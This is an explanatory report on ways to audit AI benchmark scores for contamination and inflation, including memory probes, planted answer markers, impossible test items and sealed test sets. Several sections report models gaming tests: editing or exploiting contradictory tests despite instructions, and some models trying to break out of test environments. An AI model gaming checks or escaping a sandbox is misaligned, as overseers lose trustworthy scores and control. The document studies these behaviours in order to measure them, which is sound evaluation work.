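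However, the altered tasks may be harder. An extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, and a change that nobody would make in a real project may conflict with the conventions in the rest of the code. Some of the new tests could also contain errors. Harder tasks would lower both models' scores, and the two drops differ by only 2.5 points, a gap that chance could easily produce. The replication had no control that could separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of familiarity.

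The most direct control is a set of private programming tasks in the style of DeepSWE. The auditor alters each task by the same rules, checks both versions with equal care, and runs the same agents on them. No model can be familiar with either version, so any drop measures the added difficulty. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 10 points on the private pairs, only 3.3 points of its 13.3-point drop could be due to familiarity with DeepSWE, too few to distinguish from chance. If it lost nothing, the overfitting explanation would be much stronger.

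Models that finished training before DeepSWE appeared could serve as a cheaper control, if enough of them score well enough for harder tasks to lower their scores. The auditor could then fit a curve relating these models' scores on the two versions, as *ConStat* does.

The auditor can also learn from failed attempts by running the original tests on each program that failed the altered ones. If the program passes the original tests, the agent has solved the old task and missed the change. The agent may be remembering the old task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a related case in which Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden test rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it. The agent may instead be following a habit, such as using capital letters in a filename because most projects do. The private pairs also help separate memory from habit, because an agent that ignores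 the new requirement equally often on tasks it has never seen is not remembering DeepSWE.

The creators of a new benchmark can prevent the problem by writing two versions of every task and publishing one of them, chosen at random. Neither version is then the original, and differences in difficulty tend to cancel out over many tasks. If models later do better on the published versions by more than chance would explain, the auditor can attribute the gap to publication.

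## Testing whether a model remembers the test

Replicas, rewordings and altered items reveal a leak only indirectly, through a gap between two scores. A memory probe tests for the leak itself by checking whether a model can reproduce or recognise benchmark content that was not in its prompt. The probes an auditor can use depend on whether they have access to the training data, the model's token probabilities, the benchmark before its release, or only the model's answers.

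### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test directly. A program splits each test item into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of, say, 13 words, and searches the training text for them. This misses most paraphrases, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with the Olmo 3 data, and also flags harmless text. For example, the reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so any model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages, but not necessarily the questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues give this example in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) and add that the developers who run such searches choose which benchmarks to check. Outsiders usually have to trust the developers' results.

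### Looking for unusual confidence

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it trains on. If a model assigns an unusually high probability to a test item, the item may have been in its training data, but it may also be ordinary, predictable text. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which modern models' probabilities for seen and unseen text were hard to tell apart, and small changes in wording could change the result.

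A method called CoDeC measures a model's confidence in a benchmark item, then measures it again after showing the model other items from the same benchmark. According to *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the extra examples usually make a model more confident about unseen items, because they show what kind of text to expect. For memorized items, they disrupt recall and confidence falls. The contamination score is the percentage of items on which confidence falls, so a benchmark where it falls on 150 of 200 items scores 75%. An unhelpful example could also lower an uncontaminated model's confidence, so the auditor needs to know what the same model scores on material it can't have seen.

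The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a method called Self-Critique for detecting leaks that happen after pre-training. The model answers a question and then writes an alternative answer. The auditor compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers, and takes very similar patterns as a sign of memorization. A question with only one sensible solution might also produce similar patterns.

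Access to the model's weights does not necessarily help detect small leaks. *Excess Separability* cites a test of a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to distinguish seen from unseen items in the same data set. Its AUC was 0.54 for items seen once and 0.52 for items seen twice, where guessing gives 0.5.

### The order test

Oren and colleagues use token probabilities in a test that doesn't depend on how predictable the items are. A benchmark is usually a file with its items in a fixed order. If that order is random, a model that wasn't trained on the file should, on average, assign it the same probability as any other order. A model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and will then assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

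In the simplest version, the auditor joins all the items into one long text, gets the model's probability for it, and repeats this for many random shuffles:

*p = (shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)*

With 99 shuffles, two of which beat the published order, *p* is 3/100 = 0.03. This p-value is valid, meaning that a model that has never seen the file has at most a 5% chance of getting a result of 0.05 or less, however it otherwise behaves. But 99 shuffles can't give a value below 0.01, so stronger evidence requires many more shuffles.

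The researchers' improved version cuts the file into pieces of neighbouring items, called shards, and shuffles only within each shard. For every shard it calculates

*s = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders*

and a t-test then checks whether the average *s* is above zero. The published order no longer has to beat nearly every shuffle. It only has to do better than average in shard after shard, and with 50 shards a small preference adds up to a very small p-value.

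To find out how many times a test set must appear in the training data before the test detects it, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the three that appeared ten times, the largest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The simple version would have needed some 50 billion shuffles to reach a value that low. A second experiment used one to seven copies, and the test detected a few sets at two copies and became reliable at around four.

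They then audited Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight benchmarks. Only Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy had a p-value as low as 0.001, which is borderline after correcting for the number of tests. Their negative control, BioMedLM, was trained only on medical literature and showed no significant results on seven of the benchmarks.

The test can wrongly flag a benchmark whose published order is not random, as it did with the eighth, MMLU. It flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files in BioMedLM or GPT-2, neither of which could have seen MMLU. Some files may contain numbered items or place near-duplicates side by side, which makes their order more predictable even to a model that has never seen them. Oren and colleagues dropped the 14 files and found weak signs of contamination in the rest for Llama 2 and Mistral, but they no longer treated the p-values as proof.

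The same problem could affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the order test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model except the Gemma base model. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If its file groups the questions by passage, any competent model will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffle that scatters them.

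Benchmark creators can prevent this by shuffling the items before publication and saying so. The test would still miss paraphrased items and any training file with the items in a different order. It also requires the probability that the model assigns to the text in the prompt, which many commercial APIs do not provide.

### Markers placed before release

Benchmark creators can also add a marker that a model should be able to learn only from their files. This is usually a canary string, a long random code that appears in every file. Its main purpose is to let developers find the files and remove them from their training data, and OpenAI recommends that they filter strictly for it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, the filter has failed. But the model may have learned the code from a web page that quotes it without any test items. A developer can also delete the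 code and keep the items, so a model that can't complete the code may still have trained on them.

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hides the markers in the answers, much as banks hide dye among banknotes. It adds a phrase such as "Trust your intuition" to some multiple-choice questions and lists a randomly chosen option as correct, whether or not it is. A model that trains on the file learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears. One trial added the phrase to a tenth of the questions in a set from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. After training on the file once, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the planted option on 97.5% of those questions, up from 9.2% before training.

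One phrase is not enough evidence, because a clean model that tends to answer A when unsure will match a planted A. The researchers therefore use several phrases, each with its own random option. A phrase counts as a match if the option the model chooses most often when it appears is the planted one. For a clean model and *K* options, the chance of a match is 1/*K* whatever the model's habits, since the planted option was random. With *B* phrases, the chance of at least *t* matches is

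*P = Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = t to B*

where C(*B*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* phrases out of *B*. With eight phrases and ten options, a clean model has a 57% chance of at least one match, but its chance of seven or more is only 0.000073%.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on MMLU-Pro and on another multiple-choice benchmark, Big-Bench-Hard. When they used eight phrases, every contaminated model matched at least seven, while no clean model matched more than one. With a single phrase, two of the five clean models matched on MMLU-Pro and would have wrongly appeared contaminated. The method also worked for written answers, where the planted behaviour was to begin the response in a certain way.

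DyePack needs only the model's answers, so it works through any API. However, the main experiments fine-tuned each model on the test file for a full pass, which is much stronger exposure than a few copies mixed into pre-training data. Rewriting the questions before training may also remove the phrases. Like canary strings, the method cannot protect benchmarks that are already public.

### Letting a base model write on

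For existing benchmarks, an auditor who can see only a model's answers can try to get it to recite the test. Early probes gave a model the first half of a question and asked for the rest, but a good guess can look like recall when the prompt contains much of the text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, avoids this problem by looking for test items that don't appear, even in part, in the prompt.

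The study tested four public base models (models straight from pre-training) on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one test question. The researchers removed every rule that would normally stop the model after its answer, so it kept writing up to a length limit. They then compared what it wrote with the rest of the test set.

An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, all in one place. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but paraphrases didn't count, nor did working programs that differed from the benchmark's own solution. For GSM8K, the model had to reproduce the question and the final number but not the worked solution. The table gives the percentage of each test set that leaked by this standard.

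| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote the next four in order with their reference solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original file. After one question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote matched the originals completely. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the files.

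WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence can often write the other without having seen it before. All four models "recovered" about 13% of the test, but according to the study, this should not be read as leakage.

### An adjusted score and its limits

The study also recalculates each score with every leaked item marked wrong and calls the result the Anti-Hack score. Suppose 80 of a test's 100 items have leaked, and a model correctly answers all 80 of them and 15 of the other 20. Its raw score is 95%, its Anti-Hack score is 15%, and its score on the unleaked items alone is 75%.

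The adjusted score is a lower bound because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked item without the leak. If the model would have solved 60 of the 80 leaked items anyway, its clean score is 75 and the leak inflated its score by 20 points, not 80.

Even the 75% may be misleading. With only 20 items, the margin of error is about 19 points. The 20 items may also differ in difficulty from the 80, for example if long problems are harder to solve and harder to recite. And the model may have trained on the 20 without reciting them during the probe, or training on the 80 may have improved its performance on the 20.

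The same questions apply to ERNIE's results. The last column of this table is calculated from the study's figures for the leaked share and the adjusted score.

| Benchmark | Leaked (%) | Raw score | Adjusted score | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86.5 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 |

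On GSM8K, ERNIE did almost as well on the items it hadn't recited as on the whole test. Perhaps it could solve most grade-school problems anyway and the leak added little. But a model that recites four fifths of a file in order has probably trained on the remaining fifth too. The probe results fit both explanations. The difference is larger on GPQA, with 76% correct on the recited items and 50% on the rest, although easier questions may also be easier to memorize.

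The adjusted score is not a reliable lower bound if the probe misses leaked items. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval but uses stricter tests and often a different reference solution. ERNIE recited the question for 98.8% of HumanEval+ items, but the matching solution for only 6.1%. Its adjusted score is therefore 78.7 on HumanEval+ and 3.7 on HumanEval, even though the leak is nearly the same. If reciting the question alone counts as a match, the HumanEval+ score falls to 1.2.

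The averages over the 20 benchmarks also need careful reading. The adjustment lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. MiMo loses 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3. More than a third of the loss for DeepSeek and Hy3 comes from WinoGrande, where the matches are not evidence of a leak. The new ranking also doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because the adjustment lowers its score for every question it can recite, including those it could have solved. On the GPQA items it did not recite, ERNIE scores 50.2%, within the range of the other models' full GPQA scores (47.5% to 50.9%).

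### Questioning a finished model

Models trained for conversation normally stop after answering, so an auditor has to ask for the test items. In February 2026, OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task.

GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the original fix and the hidden tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and could change the instructions, the questions and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 then adapted its approach.

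GPT-5 had the answers when it questioned the model, so it could have given them away. For every result rated "strong", a second judge therefore checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced parts of some repairs or task descriptions, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. Gemini received only a task identifier and described the change to the rule for valid usernames in Django, a web framework. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software should not query its database when the username is missing. It wrote a check for a missing username or password, though the hint did not mention passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact repair, although the model inserted the check a few lines too early.

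The Claude example is weaker evidence. Claude quoted four lines of code and a comment from the astronomy library Astropy, word for word, but these were lines that the repair deleted. A model could know them from Astropy's old source code, which an agent receives during the test anyway.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks fell into each category, so the audit shows that exposure occurred but not how much of the benchmark was affected. The audit found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete repair. Running the same 15-turn procedure on repairs made after the models' training ended would be a useful negative control, because any "strong" ratings there would have to come from hints or good guesses.

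An auditor who can't directly inspect what a model has memorized may still find signs of it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that contaminated models lost more accuracy on MATH at high sampling temperatures, and they propose using this as a stress test. The auditor would raise the temperature step by step and look for an unusually steep drop in accuracy.

### Rules that the agent was never given

Sometimes a model shows that it remembers a test while working on a task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, 2026) examined how a model from the Chinese company Moonshot works through Terminal-Bench, which gives agents command-line tasks and grades the results with hidden tests. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the model referred to rules that exist only in those tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts,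 while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

The November study repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task and a judge model checking for hidden rules. In one setting, the models simply worked on the tasks. In the other, the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it had received.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
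|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

Some of these cases may be informed guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task doesn't mention them. Textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so a model that knows music could come close without having seen the test. The six cases for Kimi K3 give a rough idea of how often guesses or errors by the judge produce a false match, though Kimi K3 may also have seen some of the rules. Guessing alone is unlikely to explain the rise from six cases to 34, unless the newer model is much better at working out what a test would check.

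Another case is harder to explain as a guess. In a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an additional correction that it thought made physical sense, but rejected it on the grounds that its instructions ruled it out. There was no such instruction in the task or in anything else the model had read while working on it. The value it submitted was within the range the hidden test accepts.

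Unlike a recited question alone, this is evidence that a remembered rule can influence an answer. But it doesn't show how many points remembered rules added to the model's score, because the model might have passed without them, and it may have failed some of the tasks on which it stated hidden rules.

### When a model recalls nothing

Failure to recall an item is weak evidence that the model never saw it. The continuation probe can find only what a model writes after a given prompt, within a limit that was as low as 256 tokens for some benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* says that a result of zero does not prove that the training data was clean. A model trained for conversation may also refuse to recite text it could reproduce, which is why GPT-5 had 15 turns and several ways of asking.

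Some leaks give a model no test text to recite. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, for example, leaked equivalents of MuSR puzzles raised scores. Oren and colleagues mention an extreme case in which someone deliberately hides an encrypted copy of the test in the model's parameters, which would be nearly impossible to find even with full access to the weights.

A negative result is more informative when the auditor knows the smallest leak the probe can detect. Oren and colleagues planted test sets in the training data of a small model and concluded from the results that the models they audited had probably not seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. But the small model trained on 20 billion tokens, while Llama 2, one of the audited models, trained on about two trillion. Ten copies are a hundred times more diluted in that much text, though Llama 2's larger size would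 help it remember them. A developer could calibrate the probe properly by planting shuffled test files in the full training run, repeated different numbers of times, and reporting the fewest copies the probe detects.

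## Items that honest work cannot get right

A correct answer is normally weak evidence of contamination, because the model may have worked it out. An auditor can rule out that explanation by using items whose marked answer no honest method can reach. However able the model is, honest work should then score zero, or whatever guessing would give, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate what it would have scored without contamination. A clearly higher score points to memory of the test, reliance on cues specific to the benchmark, or exploitation of the grader. There are three ways to get such items:

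- Find errors in the answer key. If the key to the problem about Nadia's rolls gave 37 instead of 27, a model that answered 37 would probably have learned it from the key.
- Remove information that the answer depends on. If the auditor deletes the number of bags and a model still answers 27, it is probably remembering the problem.
- Make the tests contradict the instructions. If a task asks for a function that adds two numbers and the test expects 2 + 2 to give 5, a program can pass only by breaking the instructions.

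### Errors in a speech benchmark

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 11 open speech-recognition models. Its main benchmark was VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings with written transcripts. A model's score is its word error rate, the number of words it adds, leaves out or gets wrong as a percentage of the words in the transcript. But some transcripts are wrong. A speaker may begin with "Thank you, Mr President" where the transcript has only "Mr President". A model that leaves out the thanks then scores better than one that writes down what the speaker said.

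To find such errors without checking every recording by hand, the researchers looked for places where the outputs of four of the models all differed from the transcript. They found 1,113 errors in 745 recordings, affecting about 3% of all words. Of these errors, 93% also appeared in corrections made by people. A model can't reproduce an error that it helped to flag, so the researchers scored each of the four on the errors flagged by the other three.

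They then counted how often each model reproduced the error instead of the spoken words. The table gives the results as percentages for VoxPopuli, for new Parliament recordings, and for VoxPopuli recordings with eight seconds of unrelated conversation added at the end.

| Model | VoxPopuli | New recordings | VoxPopuli plus conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 15 | 5 |
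| Granite-Speech | 21 | 12 | 20 |
| Higgs-Audio | 21 | 17 | 3 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19 | 19 | 5 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Moonshine | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Whisper-Large-v3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The first six models also have the six lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, from 5.4% to 5.8%. The other five have rates of 6.5% or more. On the human corrections, every model reproduced a larger share of the errors, up to 52% for Cohere, but the models ranked in nearly the same order.

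These percentages need a baseline, because a model can reproduce an error without having seen the transcript. For example, it may get an unclear word wrong in the same way as the transcriber did. Lebryk and colleagues therefore used VoxPopuli's procedure to collect Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training cutoff. The new transcripts contained the same kinds of errors, including missing courtesies.

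On the new recordings, the average for the first six models fell from 22% to about 15%, while the average for the other five rose from 5% to 11%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 4, so most of the original gap seems specific to VoxPopuli. The rise among the other five suggests that the new errors were easier to make, or that the panel flagged more of them wrongly. Phi-4 reproduced errors equally often in both sets, so it may have learned the Parliament's general transcription style rather than anything peculiar to the old recordings.

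### Switching the behaviour on and off

Synthetic voices allow a closer comparison, because they can read the same sentences with the errors corrected. Cohere, Parakeet, Canary and Granite reproduced fewer than 2% of the errors when a generic voice read the sentences, but many of the errors returned when the voice imitated a speaker from the test set. So neither the wording of the sentences nor the clarity of synthetic speech can explain the behaviour.

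The researchers then tried to trigger the behaviour. To sentences read in imitations of the June 2026 speakers' voices, they added eight seconds of either an unrelated VoxPopuli recording or, as a control, audiobook speech. Compared with the control, the VoxPopuli audio raised the share of errors reproduced by 10 points for Phi-4, 9 for Canary, 7 for Higgs and Cohere, and 4 for Parakeet. Granite showed no clear change. The added speech contained no information about the words being tested, so it probably worked as a cue that the recording came from the benchmark.

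Adding conversation to real VoxPopuli recordings had the opposite effect, as the last column of the table shows. Cohere's rate fell from 30% to 6%. Among the first six, Granite's rate was again the only one that hardly changed.

The models can recognize the words they leave out. In recordings that open with "Thank you, Mr President", five of the first six models never transcribed the thanks, and the other, Higgs, transcribed it only 6% of the time. When the researchers cut the recordings down to the opening words, all six transcribed them in at least 67% of cases.

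None of this establishes that the test set leaked. About 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion of the widely used version of VoxPopuli, but the high-scoring models reproduced a smaller share of the errors for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%). A model could also have learned to omit courtesies by training on the official training transcripts, which would be training on similar tasks. Lebryk and colleagues leave the cause open and note that most of the models with high rates trained on less than a million hours of speech, whereas Qwen3-ASR trained on 40 million.

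### Silenced numbers and matching spellings

Correct transcripts can also supply impossible items if the auditor removes part of the audio. Lebryk and colleagues silenced every mention of a number in a recording, such as the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", plus a short margin on either side. An honest transcriber should skip the gap or occasionally guess the number correctly.

Cohere filled in the correct number 18.5% of the time on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on the new Parliament recordings. The difference was small for most other models, and Canary and Granite did slightly better on the new recordings. On LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook readings, the best models filled in about 40% of the numbers correctly.

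Some numbers are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. The researchers therefore also measured how much the remaining sound raised the probability of the right number, compared with a completely silent recording:

*lift = [log p(number | remaining sound) − log p(number | silence)] / characters in the number*

Cohere's average lift was 1.52 on the real recordings and 0.54 when a generic voice read the same sentences. For a two-digit number, that difference makes the right answer about seven times as likely. The other words were the same in both versions, so the original voice or recording conditions must have helped. Whisper's lift was higher with the generic voice, so synthetic speech probably doesn't lower the measure for every model.

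The third probe used words with two spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli transcripts always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech transcripts have "Mister". The researchers calculated how often each model matched the transcript's spelling on each benchmark and called the lower of the two figures its switch rate. A model that writes "Mr" 90% of the time on VoxPopuli and "Mister" 80% of the time on LibriSpeech has a switch rate of 0.8. A model that always writes "Mr" has a rate of 0, and one that picks at random can't reliably exceed 0.5. Six of the 11 models were clearly above 0.5. Eight were above it on pairs such as "anyone" and "any one", where both spellings occur within LibriSpeech.

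This is the weakest of the three probes. A model can guess a spelling convention from the style of the prose without knowing the benchmark, but it could not work out a silenced number that way. Old novels often use "Mister" and "any one", so a careful human transcriber might choose those spellings on hearing old-fashioned prose.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value, so a test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so no ordinary function can pass both. The instructions stay the same, and any pass counts as an exploit.

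The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. They were told to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and never to modify the tests. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. In one conflicting task, a value had to equal two different strings. GPT-5 submitted five correct programs, all of which failed, and then wrote a special type of value that counts as equal to any string. Claude models mostly edited the tests.

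The rates depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 exploited the tests more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Stricter instructions cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. They had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help lowered GPT-5's rate further, to 9%, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

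Hiding the tests also reduced the rate almost to zero, and the few remaining passes mostly came from programs general enough to accept unexpected requirements. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code that recognized a particular test.

A pass doesn't always mean the model knew it was doing something wrong. When instructions and tests disagree, a programmer might reasonably treat the tests as the better guide to what the client wants, and a model may make the same inference. The large effect of the instructions' wording suggests that this inference explains some of the passes under the looser instructions. It is hard to justify under the strict instructions, which tell the model what to do with a faulty test. The definition of cheating in evaluations used by NIST, the US standards institute, doesn't depend on whether the model understood that it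 was breaking a rule. That suits the measurement of scores, since an invalid pass inflates a score whatever the reason.

The impossible tasks need checking too. Zhong and colleagues kept an altered SWE-bench test only if both the original repair and the unrepaired code failed it, but both also fail when the test file itself crashes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained with rewards for misbehaviour, found that the alterations had broken the test files of 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. If no agent could pass the broken conflicting tasks, GPT-5's 54% pass rate on all the conflicting tasks would be about 67% on the sound ones. If agents passed some of the broken tasks by repairing the test file, the benchmark counted reasonable work as an exploit.

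Anthropic has since run similar tests on newer models. Beth Barnes, an AI evaluation researcher, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 exploited impossible tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report infeasible tasks and not to hard-code answers. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these exploitation rates, in percent, for two 2026 models.

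| Tasks and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Coding, warned not to exploit | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Computer use, neutral | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Computer use, warned not to exploit | 31.6 | 3.8 |

The warning helped in three of the four comparisons, but Opus 4.6 exploited more computer-use tasks with the warning than without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a riskier response, in which models sometimes tried to break out of the closed test environment when they could not do a task inside it. Mythos 5.1 did so about as often as Claude Opus 5 and less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic says that its audit needs more scenarios with impossible tasks.

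### Thirty-one tasks that GPT-5.2 should have failed

Benchmarks also contain impossible items by accident. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes a LiveCodeBench problem that has infinitely many valid answers but a test that accepts only the pair (20250126, 1). That pair appears in the problem's example, so a program can pass by hard-coding it, and passing is not evidence that the model memorized the answer.

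OpenAI found stronger evidence in SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them to be so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one reason OpenAI later audited what models could recall.

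In one such item, the tests require a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to include it, noting that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model had apparently learned about the change from Django's release notes. This knowledge is useful for programming, but here it also supplied part of the answer.

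The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score that OpenAI reported for the preceding six months. But models may not have solved all of them from memory. Another task requires a function named "get_annotation", and OpenAI accepts that some models might guess the name. An auditor could estimate how often this happens by giving the same descriptions to capable models whose training ended before the repairs, or to programmers who don't know the projects, and counting how many choose the required names.

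### From impossible items to the whole score

A high rate on impossible items doesn't directly show how much the whole score is inflated. For VoxPopuli, a rough estimate is possible because the errors are part of the benchmark. They affect about 3% of the words, and Cohere reproduces 30% of them, which lowers its word error rate by about 0.9 points. Subtracting the 12% that it reproduced on new recordings leaves about 0.5 points. That is a large share of the 0.7-point gap between the worst of the first six models and the best of the other five.

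Stopping models from reproducing errors in the official transcripts gives a more direct measure of score inflation. Lebryk and colleagues removed one pattern from the internal activity of Cohere, Parakeet and Canary, which eliminated about nine in ten of the reproduced errors. Word error rates rose against the official transcripts but fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones. The rise estimates the inflation, provided that removing the pattern changed nothing else that affects the score.

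For programming tasks, exploits add to the score only where honest work would have failed. If *h* is the share of tasks that a model can solve honestly and *e* is the share of the remaining tasks that it passes by exploiting the tests, then

*inflation = (1 − h) · e*

With *h* = 70% and *e* = 54%, GPT-5's exploit rate on the conflicting tasks, the inflation would be about 16 points. But 54% is probably far too high for *e* on the standard SWE-bench, which hides its tests. Even with visible tests, the rate from *ImpossibleBench* would be a poor estimate of *e*, because models exploited the easier tasks more often, whereas their honest failures are mostly on hard ones. An agent facing a one-off change can also solve the real problem and then fake a single result, while an agent that can't solve a hard task may have to fake many. To estimate *e*, an auditor has to count exploits on the benchmark's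 ordinary tasks.

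## Sealed test sets and blind submission

Most of the designs so far are meant to detect inflated scores on benchmarks that developers can already read. A benchmark's creators can save later auditors much of this work by keeping the items secret. A sealed test set contains items that neither developers nor the public can read before scoring. In a blind submission, the developer also commits to a model before learning the items or the score.

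### From writing the items to publishing them

1. Write the items. The authors have no stake in any model, and they don't check their questions with a commercial chatbot, because the company that runs it would receive them.
2. Store them. A custodian who takes no money from developers keeps the file and publishes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Outsiders can later confirm that nobody swapped the items.
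3. Freeze the model. The developer hands over the model, or a hash of its weights, and fixes the prompt, tools, settings and number of attempts.
4. Run it once. The evaluator uses machines that the developer can't read. A rule written in advance says what happens if the run crashes.
5. Return one number. The developer learns the overall score but not which items the model got wrong, since every extra detail helps in preparing the next model.
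6. Publish the retired items, so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

Errors last longer in items that few people can read. The research group Epoch AI has made public only 12 problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the benchmark.

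### Hiding the items, the names and the score

Hiding the items from the developer prevents contamination, but evaluators can still favour a model if they know its name. Chatbot Arena prevents this by having visitors vote on anonymous replies. Favouritism is possible even when a program grades the answers by comparing numbers, because the people who run it still make choices. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two such choices. When GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out, the evaluators entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. They also found faults in two problems, and fixing these raised the scores of several OpenAI models. Both decisions were reasonable, but an evaluator who knows the models' names might be more willing to repeat a disappointing run for one company than for another.

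The developer and the evaluator should both commit to publishing a score before either sees it. Otherwise the developer can withdraw a weak model, or the evaluator can find a reason to change the scoring. The contest rules in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* require entrants to share their solutions before they see their final scores. The foundation's policy for commercial models, *ARC Prize Verified*, is looser. It requires the score of a model tested before release to be published within 30 days after release, so if the company never releases the model, the score may never be published.

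### How existing competitions do it

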